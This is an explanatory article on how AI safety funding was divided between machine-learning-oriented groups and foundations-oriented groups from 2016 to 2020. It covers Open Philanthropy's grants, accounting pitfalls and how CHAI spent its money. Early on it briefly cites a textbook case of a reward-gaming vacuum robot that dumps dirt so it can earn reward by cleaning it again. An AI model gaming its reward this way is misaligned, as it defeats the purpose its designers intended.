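# Funding of machine-learning-oriented and foundations-oriented AI safety groups, 2016–2020

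## The groups, the funders and the two kinds of research

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing a global catastrophe. Between 2016 and 2020 it was a small field with few sources of money. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic organisation, made most of the large grants, and a handful of companies employed their own safety researchers. The recipients disagreed about how to do the work. Some used machine learning, in which a program learns a task from data or from trial and error instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Others studied the mathematics of reasoning and choice, believing that a theory of intelligent behaviour was needed before anyone could make a powerful system safe. How funders divided their money between the two approaches is one measure of what they thought important.

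### Two kinds of research

Machine-learning-oriented (ML-oriented) safety research tries to make AI systems safe by working with machine-learning methods, or on the expectation that people will build advanced AI with them. One standard problem is how a machine could learn what people want from what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to maximize a numerical reward. Someone has to specify what earns the reward, and this is easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

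Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's behaviour to work out which reward the person seems to be pursuing. A robot that sees its owner drink coffee every morning will infer a taste for coffee, but the owner does not want the robot to seek coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by making the person's reward the robot's objective, whatever that reward turns out to be, and leaving the robot uncertain about the details. A harder problem is that the usual method assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, but acting efficiently can be a poor way to teach the robot what the person wants.

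In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the person knows and the robot does not. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, a very slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that started with no idea of θ would take two paperclips as a sign of a real preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person accepted 0.02 less and made one of each, the robot would conclude that the two were about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the task as a cooperative game in which the person gains by teaching and the robot by learning. They prove that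 acting as if the robot were absent is not, in general, the person's best policy.

Foundations-oriented research studies the mathematical and conceptual basis of reasoning and agency, and aims for results that hold whatever methods go into advanced AI. A typical problem is how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would give about a one in ten chance that it is a 7. That answer is inconsistent with standard probability theory, in which B must be at least as probable as A if A implies B. The digits of π are a matter of pure mathematics, so if the digit is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory can represent ignorance about the world, such as how a coin landed, but not ignorance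 about the consequences of what one already knows, which researchers call logical uncertainty.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a partial solution modelled on the stock market. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A set of prices passes the test if no trader could earn unlimited profits from it while risking a limited sum and using a strategy that a computer can calculate reasonably fast. Suppose a reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit of π after another. A trader could sell every share, pay out on about a tenth of them and make about 40 cents a share for as long as trading lasted. To pass the test, the price therefore has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can pass, but they call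 their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because the algorithm wastes computing resources and its good properties may take a very long time to appear.

The case for funding such impractical work rests partly on the history of computer chess. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recall that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without that idea it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program. Soares and Fallenstein want an equivalent for general intelligence. They concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, and that ordinary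 AI research might supply the theory in time. But they argue that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights need to come first.

The two kinds of research overlap. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda includes the problem of how a machine could learn what to value, which is close to the paperclip problem, and ML-oriented groups have done some theory. The labels describe which kind of research a group emphasized.

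### The field in 2014

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and so did all five people who wrote *Logical Induction*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Soares ran it from 2015. Its main programme covered logical uncertainty, decision theory and how an agent could reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself. In 2016 MIRI named this programme "agent foundations" to distinguish it from a new one on machine learning, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Half the research team moved to the new programme for at least a year. MIRI (2016) explained that in its general agenda it made no assumption about whether advanced AI would resemble present-day machine learning, but that recent progress had made it worth asking what would follow if it did.

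The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed until it closed in 2024. In 2014, its main contribution to AI safety was macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments matter most for humanity's long-run future. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year. FHI also did limited technical work.

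In 2014, these two organisations were almost the whole field. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of AI Impacts, a project that studies the development of AI, puts their combined spending that year at $1.75 million. About half was spent by a foundations-oriented group with little interest in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and about half by a group that mostly studied strategy. The figure covers only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster from machine superintelligence. It excludes work in mainstream computer science that might also have proved useful for safety, such as verifying that programs do what they should. By this definition, ML-oriented safety research had hardly begun.

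### The machine-learning groups

Three groups changed this. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and of the paperclip paper, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 with a grant from Open Philanthropy. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) describes the aim as replacing the usual model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, with one in which the machine is uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence of it. By 2020, CHAI had nine faculty investigators and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers. It sent most of its papers to leading AI and machine-learning conferences because Russell wanted mainstream researchers to adopt the new model.

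OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company in San Francisco, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as its first co-chairs. Most of its research aimed to make AI more capable. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano led much of the safety work, which included training systems on human judgements about their behaviour.

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, also built capable systems and had a safety team. The team's most senior figure was Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), DeepMind researchers set out the team's research direction, which was to create agents that act as the user intends. AI Impacts estimates that the team had the equivalent of three to four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had recently joined. MIRI had seven research fellows at the time.

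### The funders

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures, which has no full-time staff, usually funds them. The same grant generally appears in both organisations' databases, so adding the two together counts it twice. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but it made its 2016–2020 grants under the old name.

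Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016 to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority shaped the years that followed. Its leader, Karnofsky, explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years someone would develop AI that changed the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but thought that misuse or an accident could be catastrophic and that other philanthropists were neglecting the problem. Open Philanthropy was committing senior staff time more than money, since few grants were ready to make and Karnofsky was unsure of finding very large ones that year.

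Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He had once put significant weight on the argument that future AI would differ so much from current systems that today's technical research would probably be irrelevant. He now gave it less weight, partly because the argument is weaker if powerful AI arrives within 20 years and partly because conversations with researchers had identified concrete problems to work on. The argument seems to count most heavily against ML-oriented research, since agent foundations research is meant to stay relevant even if AI methods change. Giving it less weight therefore made ML-oriented work look like a better use of money than before.

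Karnofsky also wanted leading researchers in AI and machine learning to take leading roles in the research, and he observed that the existing safety organisations employed few people with substantial experience in those fields. He stated this preference before Open Philanthropy had made most of its large grants. He still thought that some of the older groups could use substantially more money, and his list of promising problems included a better theoretical understanding of powerful AI systems. Daniel Dewey, who worked on the cause at Open Philanthropy, had been on the staff of FHI and a research associate of MIRI. Karnofsky himself listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

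In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran a competition for research grants on "robust and beneficial" AI, with money for three years. Elon Musk paid for most of it and Open Philanthropy for part of the rest, and a panel of experts chose the winners. The round brought many academics into safety research for the first time, mostly on small projects, and some of the money went to a strategy centre connected with FHI. FLI awarded the grants in 2015, but the researchers spent the money later, so the round paid for work done between 2016 and 2020. AI Impacts assumes that they spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remainder after that. By 2016 Musk had turned his attention, and significant funding, to OpenAI.

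Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, was among the most important individual donors. He helped found FLI, gave money to MIRI, and from 2019 funded grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Safety spending at companies is harder to trace. DeepMind paid its safety researchers through its ordinary payroll, so no grant database records the cost. OpenAI took donations, but these supported the whole organisation, not just its safety team.

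### Why the comparison is in dispute

People dispute whether ML-oriented research received more money than foundations-oriented research between 2016 and 2020 and, if so, whether the funders thought it more important. Part of the dispute is about the research itself. MIRI was relatively pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without new approaches that have a firmer theoretical basis than current machine learning. *MIRI update and fundraising case* names this as one source of its disagreement with Open Philanthropy, but adds that not everyone there considered the point crucial. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism would see a large funding gap in favour of machine learning as neglect of the field's most important problem, while someone who expects advanced AI to grow out of current methods could see it as money going where it would be useful.

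People can also disagree about the size of the gap, because there are few sums and some are hard to classify. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was about 17 times what the entire field had spent in 2014, but OpenAI worked mostly on making AI more capable. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much of that grant counts as safety funding. It also depends on how FHI is classified, since most of its work on AI was neither machine learning nor the mathematics of agency. If FHI's budget counts as foundations research, that side began with nearly all of the field's money in 2014; otherwise, it began with about half.

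## Choosing what to count and on which side

Anyone comparing the two sides' funding has to decide how to sort the money and which kind of sum to count. Either decision can shift millions of dollars from one total to another, even though the funding itself is the same.

### Three ways to sort the money

The simplest rule is to sort by organisation. Funding for CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team counts as ML-oriented, funding for MIRI counts as foundations-oriented, and the person counting decides where to put FHI. Grant databases list recipients by name, so anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer. The rule also works for general support, which the recipient may spend on anything it does, such as Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, an award of $3,750,000 over three years. The drawback is that an organisation can do more than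 one kind of work.

A second method is to divide each budget by research agenda. This comes closest to what most people mean when they ask how much went to foundations research, but it requires information that organisations seldom publish. AI Impacts used a version of this method. It sorted projects into fields by reading grant abstracts and websites, and warned that some might be in the wrong field. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, AI Impacts estimated the relevant fraction from their mix of projects.

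One can also sort grants by the funder's stated purpose. This suits questions about funders' priorities, because the stated purpose reflects the funder's decision rather than what the recipient later did with the money. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for a MIRI project to help programmers and other technical people retrain for work on AI risk, mostly by paying them stipends for three to six months. Sorting by organisation would wrongly count this as money for foundations research. But a stated purpose is little help with general support grants, such as the $30 million grant to OpenAI.

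### Where the rules disagree

Five cases cause most of the trouble.

| Case | By organisation | By research agenda | By stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's work on assistance games | ML-oriented | ML-oriented, but arguable | Unclear, as the funder named no agenda |
| MIRI's machine-learning agenda of 2016 | Foundations-oriented | ML-oriented | Unclear under general support |
| MIRI's unpublished research | Foundations-oriented | Foundations-oriented, by MIRI's own account | Unclear under general support |
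| FHI's strategy and biosecurity work | Wherever FHI goes | Neither | Neither |
| OpenAI | ML-oriented, in full | ML-oriented, safety research only | Depends on how one reads the grant |

CHAI's research on assistance games, such as the one with paperclips and staples, can stay on the ML-oriented side because the robot's task is to learn a reward from behaviour, which is a machine-learning problem, and because CHAI wrote mainly for machine-learning researchers. It could also be called foundations research. The proof that the person should not act as if the robot were absent does not depend on what kind of program runs the robot, and Russell wanted to change how researchers think about AI in general. The research is also largely mathematical, but that alone does not make it foundations research, because the division is based on what researchers assume about future AI, and ML-oriented work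 can contain as many theorems as foundations work. Moving assistance games to the foundations side would require knowing their share of CHAI's budget, which Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions do not give.

MIRI's machine-learning agenda is the reverse case, since MIRI was known for foundations research but was working on problems about machine learning. It listed eight of them in May 2016. One was how a system could notice that its training data do not settle a question. If every picture of a tank shows a cloudy day and every picture without a tank shows a sunny one, the system cannot know how to classify a tank in sunshine, and it should ask. Another was how to make a system that has studied 100 burritos produce more of them without making tiny ones, which are cheaper and still count as burritos. The agenda is ML-oriented because it starts from the assumption that advanced AI would resemble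 current machine learning. A person who sorts by style would put it on the foundations-oriented side, because MIRI planned to approach the problems mainly through theory.

The sum at stake is small. In July 2016, MIRI planned to spend "about half of our time" on the new agenda from then on (*New paper*, 2016). MIRI spent $1.75 million that year (*2017 Updates and Strategy*, 2017). If half of all its costs from May to December had gone to the agenda, it would have cost about $580,000. This estimate is rough because half of the researchers' time does not equal half of the rent and events budget, and because MIRI was announcing a plan. It is also unsafe to apply the same fraction to later years. In 2017 MIRI expected only "limited progress" in the two areas that covered most of this work, partly because it planned to spend few hours on them, and it was moving effort into new projects that it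 kept private.

Those private projects are harder to sort. In *2018 Update*, Soares (November 2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Based on his account, the new work belongs with foundations research, and there is no better evidence. He described a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn, and called the research "quite contiguous" with MIRI's earlier agenda. He also thought that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new research. The work can look ML-oriented because it involved writing software to test ideas, and because MIRI had advertised in 2017 for engineers to try out safety ideas "related to machine learning". Soares accepted that secrecy would make it harder for donors to judge whether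 the work deserved support. Nobody outside MIRI can check the classification either, so a careful count would mark this money as classified on the recipient's word.

The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) work on strategy and biosecurity does not fit on either side. The largest award, $12,250,810 in July 2018, is described in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* and covers AI risk, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and macrostrategy. Its biggest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity researchers and AI governance staff. FHI also named technical AI safety among the fields that would benefit. Neither organisation gives a breakdown in its description, so anyone who sorts by organisation has to count the whole award on one side.

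Open Philanthropy's own categories do not solve the problem. It filed the $1,995,425 award described in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) under risks from advanced AI, but it filed the much larger 2018 award to FHI under global catastrophic risks. A search of the database for AI grants alone will miss the larger award, even though part of it paid for work on AI. It is better to give FHI its own column and then show how the comparison changes when FHI's funding moves from one side to the other.

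OpenAI raises a different difficulty because most of its work was on making AI more capable, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Sorting by agenda therefore requires a safety share, the fraction of an organisation's spending that pays for safety research. If the share were a tenth, a $30 million grant would count as $3 million. OpenAI's tax return for 2017 does not show the actual share. Nonprofits are asked to list the expenses of their three largest programmes, and OpenAI listed a single programme costing $28,459,690.

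Sorting grants by purpose gives two defensible answers for Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend all of it on making AI more capable. But Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership that gave it a part in overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work. Someone studying the funder's motives could therefore count the full amount as money spent for the sake of safety, but someone measuring how much safety research took place could not.

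### Pledges, awards, payments and spending

Public sources can also report the same gift as several different sums. A pledge is a public promise of money, an award is the amount a funder commits in a grant, a payment is money the recipient has received, and spending is the money the recipient uses in a given year, whoever provided it.

Pledges are the least reliable of these because the money may never arrive. FHI's 2018 award was partly a pledge. Open Philanthropy recommended "up to" £13,428,434 but had committed $12,250,810, and the rest was conditional on successful hiring. A total that uses the upper limit includes salaries for people whom FHI might never have hired.

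Awards are easier to find and are the natural choice for studying a funder's decisions, but they put several years of money under one date. MIRI's $3.75 million award of October 2017 was larger than the roughly $2.25 million MIRI expected to spend that year. Spread over its three-year term, the award comes to $1.25 million a year, or a little more than half of a budget that size. The usual remedy is to divide an award evenly over its term and count only the part that falls within the period. About 30 of the 36 months of FHI's 2018 award fell before the end of 2020, so $10.2 million of its $12.25 million counts toward the period. This method assumes steady spending, so it probably assigns too much to the early months of a grant that pays for new staff.

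Counting payments avoids the question of whether a promise was kept, but funders often give only the date and length of an award, not the date of each instalment. Payments also don't always coincide with the research they fund. AI Impacts notes that money usually takes several months to get through a university's administration, which matters for CHAI and FHI, and that work sometimes takes place before the money arrives. Independent nonprofits can also save money for later years. MIRI, for example, raised $2.29 million in 2016, about 30% more than it spent.

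Spending is the closest of the four to the amount of research, but it depends heavily on what researchers earn. AI Impacts estimated that someone who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would count for roughly ten times as much spending in its figures, which need not mean ten times as much research. The accounts of one legal entity can also leave out much of an organisation's spending. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax returns, shows the OpenAI nonprofit's expenses falling from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, but OpenAI as a whole did not shrink by that much. In 2019 it created a company, OpenAI, L.P., to increase its investment in computing and staff, and much of the cost no longer appeared in the nonprofit's accounts. ProPublica lists $29,167 in pay from the nonprofit that year for Ilya Sutskever, its research director, and $234,274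 from related organisations.

Awards sorted by purpose are the most direct evidence of what funders thought important. Spending sorted by agenda is a better measure of how much research of each kind took place, although it requires more guesswork. Either can be reasonable, but a comparison must use the same kind of sum on both sides. Comparing a three-year award to OpenAI with one year of MIRI's budget would make the ratio between them about three times too large.

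### Amendments, currencies and intermediaries

Funders sometimes change the size of an award after making it, and the old figures stay in circulation. Good Ventures' earlier description of FHI's 2018 award gives an upper limit of £13,328,434 and a commitment of $12,066,809.93, including changes up to September 2019. Open Philanthropy's later description includes two more changes, in December 2020 and January 2021, which added £100,000 to the limit and about $184,000 to the commitment. Both descriptions were correct when written. The practical solution is to take every amount from the latest version, keep the original award date and record the date of lookup. Some of the increase in FHI's award may have come after 2020, but the total increase is only 1.5% of the award.

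The same award also shows how easily currencies cause mistakes. Its upper limit, in pounds, and the commitment, in dollars, are different amounts. For a smaller grant to FHI, Good Ventures lists £1,298,023 as $1,586,224 "at the time of conversion", a rate of about $1.22 to the pound. Someone who applied that rate to the £13.4 million limit would get $16.4 million, about a third more than the sum committed. Converting old grants at a new rate creates a smaller error. At $1.35 to the pound, the £1,298,023 would appear to be worth $166,000 more, though FHI received nothing extra. The dollar amount the funder recorded at the time is the one to use.

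Money that passes through intermediaries can be missed or counted twice. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit, partly for its work with CHAI. A search for grants to CHAI or its university would miss this grant, titled *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. As its title indicates, the grant also supported BERI itself, so adding all of it to CHAI's total would overstate CHAI's funding. Double counting occurs when a gift is counted once when it reaches an intermediary and again when the intermediary passes it on. AI Impacts faced this problem with the strategy centre connected with FHI, which Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded through FLI. It counted the centre only under FHI, but cautioned that so much money passed through intermediaries that some double counting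 might remain. The safest method is to count money where it is finally used and record the route it took.

### CHAI's renewal of January 2021

The choice of end date can matter as much as these other choices. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records an award of $11,955,246 over five years, as a renewal of CHAI's founding grant. The award is dated January 2021, so extending a count of awards one month past December 2020 adds nearly $12 million to the total for ML-oriented research.

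A count of spending should exclude the CHAI renewal, which works out at about $2.4 million a year from 2021 onwards and so paid for little or no research between 2016 and 2020. The choice is harder in a count of awards, because Open Philanthropy presumably considered the renewal during 2020, and leaving it out hides how much support the funder was by then prepared to give CHAI. The best course is to keep the December 2020 limit and mention the renewal beside the total. A later limit would have to apply to every group, so it would also bring in the $3,121,861 over two years that Good Ventures recorded in 2021 for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers.

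Open Philanthropy gives the same figure, $11,955,246, and states that it dates from an update in April 2024, without giving the earlier amount or the reason for the change. Anyone who copied the figure before then may have a different total for the same grant. The current figure may also differ from what Open Philanthropy decided to give in January 2021, so it is an imperfect measure of the funder's thinking at the time.

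### The $20 million that OpenAI received in 2018

The year to which a gift is assigned can reverse a trend. OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, part of its 2018 tax return, describes a $20 million gift that was pledged in 2017 and received in 2018. OpenAI counted it as 2018 revenue in the tax return but as 2017 revenue in its financial statements. Without this example, the note's rule that "unconditional promises to give are recognized as revenues in the period received" would be ambiguous, because it could refer to the year in which the promise is received or the year in which the money is.

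Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a web version of the same return, reconciles the two sets of accounts by adding the $20 million to the $29,968,631 of 2018 revenue in the financial statements, which gives the $49,968,631 in the tax return. In the tax returns, revenue rose by half, from $33.2 million in 2017 to $50 million in 2018, but with the $20 million moved back to the year of the pledge, it fell from $53.2 million to $30 million. The two-year total is $83.2 million either way. Combining the 2017 figure from the financial statements with the 2018 figure from the tax return would count the gift twice, and doing the reverse would omit it.

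OpenAI did not name the donor in the note, so the note is evidence only of when the money arrived. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant had a published schedule of $10 million a year, which does not explain a single contribution of $20 million in 2018, even though $20 million would have remained after one annual instalment. OpenAI also had other donors.

### A checklist for published totals

1. Find out which organisations the total includes, and on which side the compiler put FHI.
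2. Look for the safety share applied to OpenAI. If there is none, the total probably includes money for making AI more capable.
3. Identify the kind of sum, and do not compare a pledge or an award with a year's spending.
4. Check the start and end dates, and whether they are the same for both sides. A total that runs into January 2021 may include CHAI's renewal.
5. Divide awards that cover several years by their length before setting them beside annual budgets.
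6. See when the compiler copied the amounts, and which exchange rate applies to grants in pounds.
7. Look for money counted twice, especially where both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy list a grant or where it passed through an intermediary.

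## Grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and other university groups

CHAI's safety funding is the easiest to total among the ML-oriented groups, because safety was its whole purpose and most of its known donations came from one funder, Open Philanthropy. From 2016 to 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded about $5.8 million to CHAI directly and $1.4 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) for work with CHAI. It also awarded about $14 million to other professors and students in machine learning, which a comparison of only CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would omit.

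### The founding grant

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI (CHAI, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). Russell led the centre with seven colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, all but one of them computer scientists.

Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the centre might study. The first was using inverse reinforcement learning to learn human values from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video. The second was how to give a machine goals that depend on concepts like "health" and "death", which people never fully define and a machine can only partly observe. The third was how human values fit together, given that people are inconsistent and have limited ability to calculate. The fourth covered conceptual questions, including the properties of an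 ideal value system and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. These questions have no obvious connection with machine learning, so the grant may have paid for some work that a strict count of funding by research agenda would leave out.

Open Philanthropy made the grant more to build a field than to support any of these topics. It expected a centre to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and to let those already in the field spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety an established part of AI research. It had the impression, from studying the history of philanthropy, that successful efforts to build new fields very often included new academic centres. It knew of no mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was as focused on the risks that concerned it most. MIRI, a nonprofit outside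 the universities, could not have offered most of this. The grant is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy valued academic standing, but weaker evidence that it thought machine learning was the better technical approach.

Russell estimated that with full funding the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant came to $1.11 million a year, less than the first-year estimate and about a sixth of the later one. For his own research and his students, Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, but most of this money was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over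 ten years, but competition was strong and a decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy chose its amount without waiting. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial support soon and understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new money, so CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016 without this grant.

### How fast CHAI spent money

Open Philanthropy attached a forecast to the grant, giving a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

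CHAI missed the forecast's $2 million spending condition. It spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and reached $2 million in 2019, a year late. Some of its support came through BERI, but even if BERI had spent its whole 2017 grant of $403,890 on CHAI in 2018, the total would have been only about $1.85 million. Including separate grants to CHAI's professors could bring the total above $2 million, but the forecast was about the centre. The miss is weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's judgement, since half of all forecasts made at 50% should fail.

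Spending also stayed far below the $7 million a year that Russell had in mind. CHAI had a budget of around $3 million for 2019 and spent two-thirds of it. In 2020 it planned to spend $2.15 million and spent $1.65 million, a shortfall it attributed to the pandemic. At the end of 2019 CHAI had about $4.65 million in cash and promised grants, enough for more than two years, so lack of money was not the immediate reason for the low spending.

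The figures show that CHAI was not spending everything it received, but it may still have been able to use more money. Russell's estimate assumed full funding, which he never had. A centre that trains PhD students also has to be able to pay them for several years, so a two-year reserve may have been ordinary caution.

### Grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Open Philanthropy funded BERI, a small nonprofit, to support CHAI because it had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. BERI could hire a contractor or part-time employee to work for CHAI. It had already helped with web development and events before the July 2017 grant, and expected that it might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators. Some of the $403,890 grant paid for BERI's core staff,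 who did the hiring and dealt with CHAI.

Later grants supported research more directly. In January 2019, BERI received $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for its collaboration with CHAI. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*, conversations with professors and students had persuaded Open Philanthropy that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years, which included a year of support for machine-learning researchers on BERI's payroll. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists a $200,000 supplement to CHAI that same month for research by graduate students and postdocs over two years.

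The three BERI grants come to $1,358,890, nearly a quarter as much as CHAI received directly. Three other grants look as if they belong in the total and do not:

- Open Philanthropy gave BERI $150,000 in general support to help it start new collaborations, so the money was not mainly for CHAI. The date is probably January 2020, because Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* refers to an earlier award that month.
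- A grant of $1,126,160 for BERI to set up a computing cluster for CHAI came after 2020.
- The publicity firm Press Shop received $17,000 to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. This may have helped CHAI's cause, but it paid for no research.

Other donors gave CHAI much less than Open Philanthropy did. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's support up to June 2022 at over $17.1 million, about two-thirds of which was the January 2021 renewal. Up to June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, which pools individual donations, had given more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of the three funders' combined total.

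### What CHAI produced

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, credits CHAI with dozens of papers since 2016 in its donor recommendation, *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. It highlights three accepted by NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The best known is the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had released it in June 2016, two months before the founding grant, so the grant cannot have paid for the original work. The other two, from 2017 and 2018, concern how a robot can treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and how a machine can act for several people at once.

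Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to bring people into the field, so counting people is a fairer test of its grants to CHAI than counting papers. CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students in the 2020–21 academic year. It usually took about seven interns a year, some of whom had technical jobs and wanted to move into safety research. Its alumni found positions at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Its annual workshop drew 85 people in May 2019, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and 150 when it moved online in 2020. By then CHAI also had 18 affiliated faculty and a staff of five. These figures don't show how many of the students would have worked on safety without CHAI.

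Founders Pledge's recommendation is not an independent check on Open Philanthropy's decision, because it relied on the knowledge of Open Philanthropy's current and former staff. Founders Pledge deferred to Daniel Dewey on CHAI's effect on the growth of the field, and Dewey had himself investigated several of the grants to CHAI and BERI.

### Grants to other professors

In 2017 Open Philanthropy began to fund well-known machine-learning researchers who had not specialized in safety. Its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* gives three aims for these grants: to train younger researchers, to make progress on technical problems and to establish AI safety as a field.

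Percy Liang first received $25,000 in March 2017, which gave him time to take part in the investigation of a larger grant. In May, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years to support Liang and about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work. His topics included defending machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, getting systems to recognize when they are uncertain, and specifying goals in ordinary language. He thought the general principles were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks, but that testing this would be much harder than testing progress on the problems themselves. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems mattered most but left the agenda open. Liang had previously changed Dewey's mind about a line of research that Dewey doubted.

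The largest award, $2.4 million over four years from July 2017, went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila), where Yoshua Bengio ran one of the leading academic groups in deep learning. Of this, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and $800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Many of the most talented machine-learning researchers passed through Bengio's lab before moving to other universities or companies, so a grant there could influence people far beyond Montreal.

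Mila is also the clearest case of a group with little room for more funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), Bengio estimated that he could productively use an extra $400,000 a year for safety research, and Pineau and Precup estimated that they could use $200,000. Open Philanthropy funded both amounts in full. Some of its advisers had reservations about Bengio's plans, but it would have considered the grant worthwhile even if he had pursued exactly the projects he proposed. The researchers' capacity set the size of the award, so a small grant does not necessarily mean that the funder was unenthusiastic.

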